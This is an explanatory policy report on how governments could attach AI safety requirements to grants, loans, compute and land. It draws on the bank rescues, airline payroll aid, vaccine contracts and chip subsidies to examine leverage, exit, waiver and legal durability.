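# Attaching AI safety requirements to public money: lessons from bank rescues, vaccine contracts and chip subsidies

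## What conditions on public money are, and which programmes tested them

Governments support private companies with grants, loans, share purchases, tax credits and advance orders, and they often ask for something in return. A bank that takes rescue capital may have to limit its executives' pay, and an airline that takes help with its wage bill may have to stop paying dividends. Economists call this practice conditionality, and it long predates the recent rescues. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) describes how firms in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1960s got subsidised credit and tax breaks only if they met export targets. Korean firms that missed their targets could lose that credit, and the state sometimes handed their assets to competitors, according to *Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025).

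Conditions on public money could also carry AI safety requirements, meaning obligations whose purpose is to reduce severe harm from an AI system. A company might have to test a model before releasing it, protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or report serious incidents to an authority. A legislature can demand all of this through ordinary regulation, which has the large advantage of binding every company within its scope, while conditions bind only those that take the money. Conditions are appealing because a company agrees to them by signing, a government can negotiate them one company at a time, and losing the support is a penalty on top of whatever the law provides. Bulfone and colleagues regard conditions as one of the few tools left to states that face very powerful firms, and they note that subsidies can also win those firms'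 acceptance of later regulation. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, might want public computing power, land or, in a crisis, a rescue. Nobody wrote the large programmes of the past two decades with AI safety in mind, though, so any lessons for it have to be drawn by analogy.

### What counts as a condition

Mazzucato and Rodrik distinguish behaviour that a subsidy brings about by itself from behaviour that the government demands in return. They do not count higher exports as a condition of an export subsidy, because firms earn the subsidy by exporting. It becomes conditional if the government also requires the exporter to train its workers or clean up its production, which the firm would normally see as an extra cost. An entry rule also works as a condition if it leads firms to change what they do in order to qualify. For example, some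 firms may adopt clean technology to enter a scheme that requires it, whereas a scheme open only to small firms does not require any firm to change.

On this definition, many of the terms in a subsidy contract are not conditions. A chipmaker that takes money to build a factory, and builds it, has done what the money was for. Wage support for airlines is harder to classify. A promise not to lay anyone off is close to what the government is paying for, while a ban on dividends is clearly separate from it. Bulfone and colleagues use a broader definition that includes production, investment and employment quotas.

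The narrower definition fits AI safety better. A company that receives cheap computing power will use more of it without being told to, but the subsidy gives it no reason to test its models more thoroughly. Delivery terms are still useful evidence, because funders would need the same tools to enforce a safety requirement. These tools include deadlines, payment in tranches (instalments released only when the recipient has met stated terms) and clawback (the right to recover money already paid).

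Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions along four dimensions. The first is the behaviour they target, such as affordable access to the resulting product, the direction of the firm's work (towards lower emissions, say), a public share in profits, or reinvestment of profits in research or training. Safety is not on their list and would probably come under direction. The second is whether every recipient gets the same terms or can negotiate its own. Pamilih, who summarised the taxonomy for a Harvard project on industrial policy, gives the example of KfW, Germany's state development bank: its loans for energy-efficient building had fixed standards and interest rates but flexible repayment. The third is how the state and the firm split risk and reward. Under Israel's research grants, for instance, a firm must repay the money only if it turns a profit. The fourth is measurement, meaning whether the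 contract has criteria that someone can check and who checks them.

Bulfone and colleagues also distinguish hard-coded from soft-coded conditions, terms they borrow from programming. A hard-coded condition names a specific behaviour or output that the funder can monitor directly, such as a wage floor or an emissions cap. Under the Inflation Reduction Act, the US clean-energy law of 2022, a firm that commits to paying prevailing wages and then fails to do so owes $5,000 for each affected worker, or $10,000 if it disregarded the rule on purpose. A soft-coded condition changes how the firm is run or what it must disclose, and leaves the resulting behaviour open. Canada's pandemic loans to large employers obliged borrowers to keep reporting their current and projected greenhouse gas emissions. Seats for independent directors and state shareholdings with a veto are also soft-coded conditions.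 Most programmes use both types.

Soft-coded terms are harder to enforce because they don't specify a single deliverable. But they can cover situations that nobody foresaw when the contract was signed, and Bulfone and colleagues think this makes them useful in frontier industries, where no one yet knows the right benchmarks. AI is one of these industries. A contract that names today's safety tests may be out of date within a year, but one that asks only for good safety governance may be impossible to breach.

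### Four programmes

Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) on 3 October 2008, weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and financial firms became unwilling to lend to one another. It authorised $700 billion for the programme and later cut the limit to $475 billion. *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023), the closing account by GAO, Congress's audit office, puts payments at $443.5 billion and the final cost, after repayments and other income, at $31.1 billion. The bank programme alone paid $204.9 billion to 707 institutions. In return, the Treasury took preferred stock (shares that receive dividends before common shares and usually carry no ordinary vote) or debt, along with warrants (rights to buy a company's shares later at a preset price). Other money went to the insurer AIG and the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler. The law also restricted executive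 pay, and Congress later tightened those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)*. The government gained outright control of a few companies, and at the peak owned 92% of AIG's common equity and 60.8% of General Motors.

In April 2020, US airlines carried 96% fewer passengers than a year earlier. Congress passed three laws, starting with the CARES Act in March, that provided $63 billion in grants for airline payrolls, and the Treasury distributed $59 billion of it. These figures come from CBO's *The Treasury’s Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026), a review by Congress's budget office. By the end of 2020 the Treasury had approved payroll money for 352 passenger airlines, 39 cargo airlines and 220 contractors, according to CRS's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV*, though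 the four largest airlines received $42.8 billion over the three rounds. Recipients agreed to maintain certain air services and, until set dates, not to lay off workers, put them on unpaid leave or cut their wages. They also accepted limits on executive pay and a ban on dividends and share buybacks. According to CRFB's *COVID Money Tracker*, from a budget watchdog, the first round's ban on layoffs ran to 30 September 2020 and its ban on dividends and buybacks ran a year longer. Passenger airlines that received more than $100 million had to give the Treasury interest-bearing notes worth 30% of the excess, and those with publicly traded shares also had to give it warrants.

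The Covid-19 vaccine contracts of 2020 and 2021 were purchases. Governments ordered doses from several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work. They signed each contract separately, so there is no single total to compare with the other programmes. The best-known conditions are in the British government's deal with AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford, whose supply agreement dates from August 2020. The state guaranteed demand, and the company agreed to produce without profit. Venugopalan, writing for the same Harvard project, credits this arrangement with 2.6 billion doses at accessible prices in 170 countries. The conditions covered price and access, and the deal also shared the risk of failure.

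The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States and created a tax credit for investment in factories and equipment. By mid-July 2026 the Department of Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April. The conditions barred companies from spending the money on buybacks or dividends and, for ten years, from significantly expanding chip production in China. Of the 40 projects that had awards by July 2025, GAO counted 27 with terms requiring companies to share profits above a threshold. Construction workers had to receive prevailing wages, and Commerce also asked for childcare for workers. It paid in tranches as each project reached its milestones, and it kept the right to claw money back.

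The bank rescue, the airline grants and the vaccine contracts were emergency measures. The CHIPS Act was not, although a chip shortage helped prompt it. The Treasury announced its bank programme eleven days after TARP became law. Commerce announced its first final chip award in September 2024, more than two years after Congress voted the money, according to the timeline in CRS's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). An emergency tends to make firms more willing to accept terms, but it leaves officials little time to write them or to check anything. The vaccine contracts do not quite fit that pattern, because the government needed the vaccines at least as much as the firms needed the contracts.

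### Two tests of success

Mazzucato and Rodrik propose two ways to judge a condition. The narrower test is whether it got the firm to do something it would not have done otherwise. Compliance alone does not show this. An airline that had lost nearly all its passengers in April 2020 was unlikely to pay a generous dividend that spring anyway, so its full compliance with the dividend ban is little evidence of what the ban achieved. The same ban may have had much more effect in the summer of 2021, when traffic was recovering.

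The broader test, whether the public value of the result was worth its direct and indirect cost, is much harder to apply. For the airline grants, CBO finds that the aid helped to stabilise employment, since airline jobs had fallen by only 17% at the end of 2020 while air travel was still down by more than half. It also finds that some major airlines might have turned to banks, bond markets or bankruptcy courts instead, and that several raised over $50 billion privately. This evidence concerns the whole package, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the no-layoff promise and how much from the cash.

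Conditions can also deter firms from taking part. Schmitz, in *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, describes an EU scheme that lets member states subsidise strategic industries if each project passes demanding tests of need and novelty. Approval routinely takes four to five years, and 14 of the 27 member states have never taken part. A condition that works well on every firm that signs can still fail overall if it drives away the firms the programme most needs. Mazzucato and Rodrik do not try to measure causal effects, and they concede that they did not pick their cases at random. Their work is therefore a much better guide to what governments have tried than to what succeeded.

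### Four ways a condition fails

Exit means lawfully escaping a condition by refusing the support, repaying it or replacing it with other money. In 2020 the Treasury offered air carriers and related businesses $21.2 billion in loans, separate from the payroll grants, but they borrowed only $1.9 billion. CBO attributes the weak demand partly to the loans' strict terms and partly to the grants, which were a better deal. Banks that repaid TARP early also escaped its pay rules.

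Substitution means complying with the wording of a condition while reaching the result it was meant to prevent in some other way. Airlines that had promised not to lay anyone off could still shrink their workforce by offering staff voluntary separation packages. Schmitz reports a clearer case from the EU scheme, where firms have begun to size projects just below the €50 million threshold for clawback rules.

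An undetected breach is a violation that the funder does not see or cannot prove. There can be no clear example of one, only cases that came close. The Treasury paid the airline grants on figures that recipients certified themselves, without an independent review, and by September 2024 it had reclaimed nearly $150 million in improper payments. Some of these payments arose because the rules did not define executive compensation clearly, so not every recipient was cheating. The sum counts only what auditors found, and the published record of any programme will likewise make undetected breaches look rarer than they are.

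Waiver is the funder's decision to drop, soften or not enforce a condition. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the Commerce Department renegotiated awards with 14 chip companies. GAO found that the amendments removed some requirements to provide childcare, ended profit-sharing for two projects and, in Intel's case, deleted the remaining construction milestones in exchange for shares. The companies had broken no rule, and better monitoring would not have preserved the terms, because the department responsible for enforcing them had agreed to the changes.

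## Judging how much the recipient needs the money

A company should accept a condition if the support still leaves it better off than its next best source of funds. The funder's leverage is therefore the gap between the two before the condition is attached. Suppose a bank can borrow $10 billion from the government at 5% a year when private lenders would charge 12%. The public loan saves it $700 million a year, so it should accept conditions that cost less than that. If private rates then fall to 6%, the saving drops to $100 million a year, and the bank has a reason to repay the loan if the same conditions cost more than that.

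The funder's leverage is usually greatest just before the first payment, when the firm still stands to lose all of the support. Once the firm has the money, the funder can only threaten to hold back later instalments or try to recover what it has paid. Meanwhile the emergency passes, private investors return and the firm needs public money less. This makes it harder to get a condition to last, because the firm is in a stronger position when it has to honour the condition than when it agreed to it.

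The gap also has to be judged from the decision-makers' point of view. A cap on executive pay may cost a bank very little, but it takes a lot from the chief executive, who has a large say in whether the bank accepts the money.

### Firms that refused

Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch studied 263 publicly traded banks that had won approval for TARP money. According to Hayward (2012), writing for Boston College, 35 of them, or 13%, turned the money down, and banks with higher-paid CEOs were more likely to refuse. Carter said the team did not know exactly why these banks refused, though some prominent bankers had complained about the pay limits. Highly paid CEOs also tend to run larger banks that can raise money elsewhere, so the correlation alone does not prove that pay was the reason. But the sample leaves out any bank that the terms deterred from applying, so 13% may understate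 the terms' effect.

The banks that refused the money later lent as much as those that accepted it and had equally strong capital ratios. Cadman concluded, in University of Utah's *New Study Finds TARP Recipients Succeed, Despite Exec Pay Limits* (2012), that the pay limits had made the funds' allocation more efficient by steering money towards the banks that needed it. That is a reasonable result for a rescue, which is meant to help weak banks, but it would be a poor one for a programme meant to spread safety requirements, since the companies best able to refuse are likely to be the ones training the most capable models.

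Boeing was the best-known company to refuse government aid in 2020. In March it asked for government support for the aerospace industry, but its chief executive said he would look at other options if the Treasury wanted a stake in return. At the end of April Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds and announced that it did not plan to take government money. It could borrow that much partly because the Federal Reserve had promised in March to buy corporate bonds, which brought investors back to the market. The Federal Reserve had thus improved Boeing's alternative to the Treasury's conditional loans. A funder that wants to keep its leverage has to consider how such general support affects the recipient's alternatives to its offer.

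### Banks that left early

TARP's designers expected banks to leave the programme eventually. *The Cohabitation of Institutional Investors with The Government*, by Wang, Jory and Ngo, explains that the Treasury's preferred stock paid a dividend of 5% for five years and 9% after that, which gave banks a reason to repay as time went on. Under the contracts, however, a bank could not repay in the first three years unless it had sold new shares worth at least 25% of the Treasury's investment, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the programme's special inspector general.

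Congress removed that limit in the stimulus law of 17 February 2009. The law required the Treasury, after consulting the bank's regulator, to let a recipient repay without a waiting period and whether or not it had replaced the money from another source. The law also gave recipients more reason to repay by tightening the pay rules. According to Faegre Drinker's *Economic Stimulus Package Imposes New Executive Pay Restrictions on TARP Recipients* (2009), a law firm's note to clients, the new rules also covered firms that had already taken the money.

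Banks also worried that Congress or the Treasury would add further restrictions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on this concern and note that some banks repaid within three months. In March 2009 the House of Representatives did pass a bill to put punitive taxes on bonuses at TARP recipients. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a 2012 study by Bayazitova and Shivdasani found that the bill's passage lowered the market value of the affected banks, and that banks which repaid saw their share prices rise on the announcement. AI safety requirements need updating as models change, but a recipient that fears open-ended updates has more reason to leave the programme.

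In June 2009, eight months after the first nine banks agreed to take capital, nine of the 17 largest recipients repaid the Treasury and left the program. They included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, which alone had received $25 billion. To qualify, a bank had to meet the capital targets of that spring's stress tests and sell new common stock to private investors. Selling the stock effectively proved that the bank no longer needed the Treasury's money, so regulators let banks leave at about the time the government lost its leverage over them.

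Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, examined which banks left during 2009. Banks were significantly more likely to leave early if their chief executives had earned a lot in 2008 or if they raised private capital in 2009. Early leavers also tended to be larger and more profitable, with stronger capital ratios and fewer troubled loans. These are associations, and they don't separate a bank's desire to leave from its ability to repay. The original recipients, eight banks after a merger, were an exception to the pattern of stronger banks leaving first. They had received $165 billion of the $245 billion that went to banks, and their common equity was weak compared with that of other recipients at the end of 2008. Yet all eight raised common equity in 2009 and at least partly repaid, which suggests that a weak balance sheet did not keep a bank in the programme if investors were willing to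 buy its shares.

The last large banks to leave the programme had to negotiate their exit. In November 2009 the Federal Reserve offered to let them leave sooner if they issued at least $1 of new common equity for every $2 they repaid. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC asked to do this, then objected to the amount of stock required. When Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo repaid in December, only Citigroup met the one-for-two minimum. SIGTARP concluded that regulators had relaxed their criteria within weeks, partly because the banks wanted to escape the programme's pay limits and stigma, and partly because the government wanted to reduce its own stakes. The Treasury also urged Wells Fargo to hurry. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, defended pressing banks to raise private capital early, saying it was good for the economy.

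Even so, regulators got the banks to raise capital in return for letting them leave TARP. The three banks sold $49.1 billion of new common stock around their exits, and SIGTARP found that the largest banks left TARP better capitalised than they had entered it. The banks disliked the pay rules so much that regulators could trade permission to escape them for capital, which the regulators cared about more. A funder can therefore use an unpopular condition to bargain for something else, but only while it is prepared to refuse.

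By the end of August 2011, the Treasury had recovered 89.4% of the money it had put into banks. This was an excellent financial result but a less effective way to govern the banks, because the conditions had ended soonest for many of the largest firms. The benefits seem to have lasted longer than the conditions. Berger and Roman (2013) studied US commercial banks from 2005 to 2012 and found that TARP raised its recipients' market share and market power relative to other banks. The gains came mainly or entirely from the banks that repaid early. If a safety requirement ends on repayment, an AI company could similarly use public support to get through a bad year, then repay it and drop the requirement once it was strong again.

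### Bailout stigma

Firms had another reason besides the pay rules to refuse a rescue, because accepting one reveals that a firm may need it. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called the TARP money a scarlet letter, and Ford refused rescue loans partly to present itself as the healthiest of the Detroit carmakers. Economists call this bailout stigma, and *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2020) models how it changes firms' behaviour.

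In the model, each firm owns assets whose quality only the firm knows. In each of two periods, the firm can invest in a worthwhile project but can fund it only by selling an asset. It sells if the price plus the project's net gain is at least what the asset is worth to it. Buyers cannot tell good assets from bad, so they pay no more than the average value of the assets firms are willing to sell.

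Suppose asset values in such a market range evenly from 0 to 1, and the project costs 0.3 and brings a net gain of 0.2. At a price of 0.3, every firm with an asset worth up to 0.5 would sell. The average asset on offer would be worth only 0.25, so buyers would lose money. A higher price would draw in better assets but increase the buyers' loss. The market freezes because nobody offers enough to fund the project, and good investments do not happen.

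The government can end the freeze by buying assets at a generous price in the first period. But buyers in the second period can see which firms took the offer, and they suspect those firms of holding worse assets. Che and colleagues find two possible outcomes.

In the outcome called short-lived stimulation, strong firms take the government's money and then stay out of the private market in the second period, because buyers there would treat them as weak. Other firms try to avoid the stigma by selling privately at a discount in the first period, which lowers private prices in that period too. The private market ends up worse off than it would have been without a bailout, although the public money still pays for some investment at the start.

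In the alternative, delayed stimulation, the offer is generous enough to attract a large share of the weak firms, so refusing it becomes a credible sign of strength. Strong firms go without funds in the first period and raise them on good terms in the second. Overall trade reaches the level the government could have achieved by keeping the recipients' names secret. Once the model includes the public cost of a bailout, no other design does better. Refusals can therefore be a sign that the policy is working. Offering several programmes makes the stigma worse, because it gives firms more ways to signal.

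The model doesn't include conditions, so applying it to conditional funding takes some interpretation. In the model, strong firms refuse even unconditional offers, which is another reason not to blame the pay rules for all 35 refusals. If a burdensome condition works like a lower purchase price, it makes the offer less generous and could lead to the worse of the two outcomes. But the funder's purpose matters most. A finance ministry that wants private markets to work again can be content when strong firms refuse, while a government that wants those firms to accept safety requirements fails each time one refuses.

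In October 2008 Treasury secretary Henry Paulson pressed the heads of nine large banks to accept $125 billion together, so that no single bank would be stigmatised for taking the money. An AI programme could similarly offer the same terms to every large developer at once. But a developer with plenty of cash could still decline, and a government able to force it to accept would probably do better to regulate it directly.

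### When the funder cannot let the recipient fail

The more a company needs public money, the more leverage the government has, unless the company's collapse would do serious damage to others. In that case the government cannot credibly threaten to withdraw its support, and the company knows it. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term for state-owned firms in socialist economies, which overspent because they expected the state to cover their losses.

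The Treasury described its first bank programme as one for healthy institutions and put $25 billion into Citigroup. Within weeks the bank was close to failure, and the government put in another $20 billion and guaranteed part of the losses on a $306 billion pool of assets. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion over 2008. Few firms have needed public money more, but a threat to withhold it would have been hard to believe. In Bank of America's case, officials wanted something from the bank. They feared what would happen if it abandoned its purchase of the failing investment bank Merrill Lynch, so they pressed it to go ahead and gave it $20 billion more.

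Investors may not believe a government that promises not to rescue anyone. *Ending "Too Big To Fail"* (Gormley, Johnson and Rhee, 2011) studies South Korea's crisis of 1997 to 1999, when the government had a general policy against bailouts. The largest conglomerates could still sell bonds at prices that implied very little risk of default, because investors expected the government to rescue them anyway. Investors would also doubt a promise to cut off a company that breaks a safety requirement.

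A funder has leverage only if the recipient needs the support and the funder can tolerate the consequences of withdrawing it. If the funder can't tolerate them, it needs a penalty that falls on specific parties, such as the company's shareholders or managers, rather than on the company as a whole. The government could not let AIG fail, but it took most of the company's common equity.

### Three kinds of AI recipient

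A university laboratory or a small start-up often lacks computing power and has few ways to get it. It can rent capacity from a cloud company, but it cannot sign the long contracts that bring prices down. Even a buyer as large as Anthropic has told investors that it pays significantly more for capacity under short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A free allocation of public compute is therefore worth a lot to a small user, and the government can withdraw it without endangering anyone else, so both parts of the test are met. But these recipients rarely train the most capable models, so the government has the most leverage where the severe risks are probably smallest.

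Anthropic, for example, is a frontier developer with ready investors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

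In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, the company enlarged the offering by about 19%, priced the shares above its target range and raised a further $26 billion privately. The share sale alone raised about twice what the CHIPS Act set aside for semiconductor manufacturing. No plausible grant would give a government much leverage over a company in this position.

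This could change because Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at only $70 billion, less than half of the funds Anthropic had available in September, before the share sale. These contracts are simply the cost of expansion as long as revenue grows quickly, but if growth stalled for a few years, they could leave the company in need of money. For now, it lacks cheap computing capacity that is available soon, so public land with a power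 connection might interest it more than money would.

The third kind of recipient is a frontier developer that has lost access to capital. OpenAI has not, but its recent figures give some idea of how a company might. Press reports collected by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations. It was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation. Its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*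 (Landymore, 2026) puts it at $13.5 billion for the latest quarter.

OpenAI also has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini. It expects to burn $45 billion this year. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. Because OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, it has strong reason to avoid a rescue that would make it look weak. It would probably exhaust its private options before accepting demanding terms from a government.

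By then the soft budget constraint could already apply. Chipmakers, data-centre builders and their lenders have invested expecting developers to honour their contracts. On the day of the reports about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, though Nvidia also faced a difficult Senate hearing. One day's trading is weak evidence of how much damage a developer's failure would do. A government may also find it easier to let an AI company fail than a bank, since a new owner could take over the company's models and data centres through bankruptcy, whereas a failing bank can start a panic within days.

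If a government cut off a developer's funding for breaching safety requirements, it could increase the risk that the requirements were meant to reduce. The company might respond by shrinking its security and safety teams, or by selling its model weights to raise cash.

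## Choosing the form of support and the legal basis

A funder that can only cut a company off completely will hesitate to do so, so it also needs smaller penalties. The form of support largely determines which penalties are available. A lender can call in a loan and a landlord can end a lease, but a tax authority can do little except refuse or recover a credit. The form also affects how easily the recipient can leave. The table shows the usual terms for each form, though a contract can add to most of them.

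| Form of support | What the funder can demand | What it can do after a breach | How the recipient can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred stock with warrants | Dividends, a share of later gains, limits on pay and payouts | Sue; appoint directors if the contract allows it | Buy the shares back, on the terms the contract or the law sets |
| Common stock | A vote, plus board seats or vetoes if it negotiates them | Vote against the management; sue under any side agreement | Only if the government agrees to sell |
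| Grant in tranches | Milestones, reports, conduct related to the programme | Withhold the next tranche, end the grant, claw money back | Give up the remaining tranches |
| Loan or guarantee | Regular accounts, collateral, limits on payouts and other borrowing | Demand early repayment or seize collateral on a loan; a guarantee usually still protects the lender | Repay early |
| Advance purchase | Delivery dates, price, quality, access | Refuse the goods, withhold the balance, cancel the order | Deliver, or refund the advance if the contract allows it |
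| Tax credit | Facts that a tax return and an audit can establish | Deny or recover the credit | Stop claiming it |
| Land lease | Rules for the site, access for inspectors | Order the tenant to fix the breach, then end the lease | Move out and abandon whatever it cannot move |
| Allocation of computing time | Rules for work on the machine, test results before more hours | Suspend the account | Train elsewhere |

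Under TARP, the Treasury's preferred stock let it elect two directors to a bank's board only after the bank had missed six dividend payments. A funder that wanted the same power after a safety breach would have to write that trigger into the contract. Common stock carries a vote, and the company cannot end the government's stake by repaying. But a government with a large stake loses money whenever it fines the company or delays a product, so it has a reason to regulate the company leniently.

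### Why some support is easier to stop

When a funder provides support gradually, through grant tranches, leases or computing time, it can respond to a breach by withholding the rest. With a grant, this threat weakens with every payment. Suppose a company is due $1 billion in ten equal tranches and would save $300 million by dropping a safety condition. After the eighth payment only $200 million remains, so the company would be better off breaking the condition and forgoing the rest, unless the funder can claw back earlier payments. Making the last tranches larger would reduce this incentive.

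Under a lease, the threat of eviction can grow stronger after signing. A company that has built a data centre on public land, such as the sites the Department of Energy has offered to developers, could lose the use of a building worth far more than the rent. Its lenders will probably insist on time to fix any breach before the government can evict the company.

Computing time is the quickest form of support to stop, since the operator of the public computer can suspend an account the same day. But the operator cannot take back a model that the company has already trained, and once the company has copied the weights to its own machines, it may no longer need the public computer. The operator should therefore require test results before it lets the company copy the weights.

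It is much harder to attach conditions to a tax credit. Every company that meets the criteria in the law receives it, and no official chooses the recipients or negotiates with them. The tax office checks the claim afterwards, using accounts and receipts, and has no expertise in judging whether a company tested a model properly. Confidentiality rules also limit what it can tell other agencies.

A tax credit can be worth more than a negotiated grant. When Intel (2024) announced its CHIPS award of up to $7.86 billion, it said the grant came on top of a 25% investment tax credit and that it planned to invest more than $100 billion in the United States. If only half of that spending qualified, the credit would be worth $12.5 billion, but the negotiated terms covered only the grant.

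Congress can still attach simple conditions to a credit. A company that significantly expands chip production in China within ten years can lose the chip credit, and the wage rules in the Inflation Reduction Act work because payroll records show what each worker earned. For AI safety, Congress could have a specialist body certify that a company had done its tests, so that the tax office only had to check for the certificate. One clear advantage over a contract is that no agency could bargain the condition away.

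### Which legal basis lasts longest

Some conditions are also harder than others for a later government to undo, depending on their legal basis. The usual bases, from hardest to easiest to undo, are a statute, a regulation, a signed contract, an executive order and an agency's stated preference in a call for applications.

Congress can repeal a statute only by passing a new one through both houses, normally with the president's signature. A statute can also override contracts, as the 2009 stimulus law did with TARP's limits on early repayment. Congress wrote some penalties into the CHIPS Act itself. According to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, the department must recover a company's full award if the company knowingly does certain sensitive research with a foreign entity of concern. It must also progressively recover money from projects that miss their target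 dates, although it may waive parts of this rule when the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause.

The rules on share buybacks had a weaker basis. The law only stopped companies from spending CHIPS money on buybacks, so a company could still pay for them with other cash. Officials wanted companies to refrain from buybacks altogether, but CHIPS for America's *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023), a fact sheet for applicants, made this only a preference, which was less durable than a legal ban. Applicants had to describe their buyback plans for the next five years, and the programme office would favour those that promised restraint.

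To change a regulation, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that can survive a court challenge. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed an overhaul of the rules for federal grants. The proposal had drawn nearly 49,000 comments by 8 July, and the office hoped to put it into effect on 1 October, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026).

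Congress then stopped it with one section of a temporary spending law, which the president signed on 2 September, as BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension* (2026) explains. A statute overrides a regulation but may expire much sooner, and this block ends with the spending law on 11 December 2026. According to a campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, none of the proposed funding bills would renew the block.

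A signed contract normally survives a change of government, and neither party can change it alone. But the two parties can agree to amend it at any time, without a vote or a public consultation. A contract therefore protects a company well from new demands, but does little to protect the public if the funder loses interest in the existing ones. Outsiders usually cannot enforce the contract. NIST's call for applications, for example, stated that it gave third parties no enforceable rights.

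A president can revoke an executive order with a signature. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed the government to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Revoking an order does not in itself cancel contracts that agencies signed under it.

A preference in a call for applications is the easiest to drop, because the agency can leave it out of the next call. It can still help when many companies want the money, since they may compete by promising more than the law requires. The agency then has to write the winner's promises into the award. For AI safety, the most durable arrangement would probably be a statute that sets the basic duty to test and limits waivers, and a contract that specifies the tests.

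### The ordinary remedies for a broken grant condition

The default remedies for federal grants are in Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and they bind recipients only where the funding agency has adopted them in its own regulations. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Remedies for noncompliance*, section 200.339, the agency can first impose extra conditions, such as closer monitoring. If it decides that these cannot solve the problem, it can do one or more of the following:

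- withhold payments until the recipient corrects the breach;
- refuse to cover some or all of the costs of the activity in question;
- suspend or end the award, in whole or in part;
- start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards;
- withhold further funds for the project or programme;
- use any other remedy the law provides.

Most of these penalties can cost the recipient no more than the grant. A company that releases an untested model might lose $50 million of public money and earn far more from the release. Barring the company from federal awards could hurt it much more, but only if it has or wants other government business. The list also doesn't specifically include a way for the agency to make the company run the missing test.

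Section 200.340 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Termination*, also lets a recipient end its award easily, by sending the agency written notice with its reasons and an effective date, although some duties on closing the accounts continue. If the agency ends an award because of a material breach, it must record this in SAM.gov, a federal database, once the recipient has exhausted its appeals or let 30 days pass without saying it will appeal. Other agencies can see the record, which gives a company with federal customers some reason to comply.

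An agency can also end an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms and the law allow it. The Education Department ended more than $2 billion of grants in progress during 2025, and courts often objected, according to Stone's *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's proposed *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would put a broad version of this power into most discretionary awards but exempts CHIPS awards. The office argues that the government has long been able to end procurement contracts for its own convenience and should have a similar power over grants.

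*Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, counters that the administration has already cancelled grants over matters unrelated to their purpose. The power to cancel grants has some appeal for a safety funder, who could stop paying without proving a breach. But a company will value support less if any new official can cancel it, and it will accept fewer conditions in return. The company may also be unable to tell a safety penalty from a political one.

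The same proposal would let agencies temporarily halt funded work. Procurement contracts already allow this for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. A similar clause would suit AI better than a general right to cancel, because an agency could pause a training run on a public machine while it investigated a worrying result.

### Other transactions

Congress has authorised some agencies to depart from these standard terms by signing binding agreements that the law calls "other transactions". *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* (Halchin, 2011) explains that these are not procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, and that no statute defines them. The federal law requiring open competition for contracts does not apply to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*. The parties can also negotiate their own terms on payment, intellectual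 property and remedies, which is one reason the government used other transactions for some Covid-19 vaccine agreements.

An agency first needs the right legal authority. The Defense Department's other transaction authority covers research and prototypes, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), and might not extend to an ordinary purchase of computing power. The CHIPS Act is broader, letting Commerce sign other transactions "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate" and, according to the U.S. Code, require payments from companies as a condition of support.

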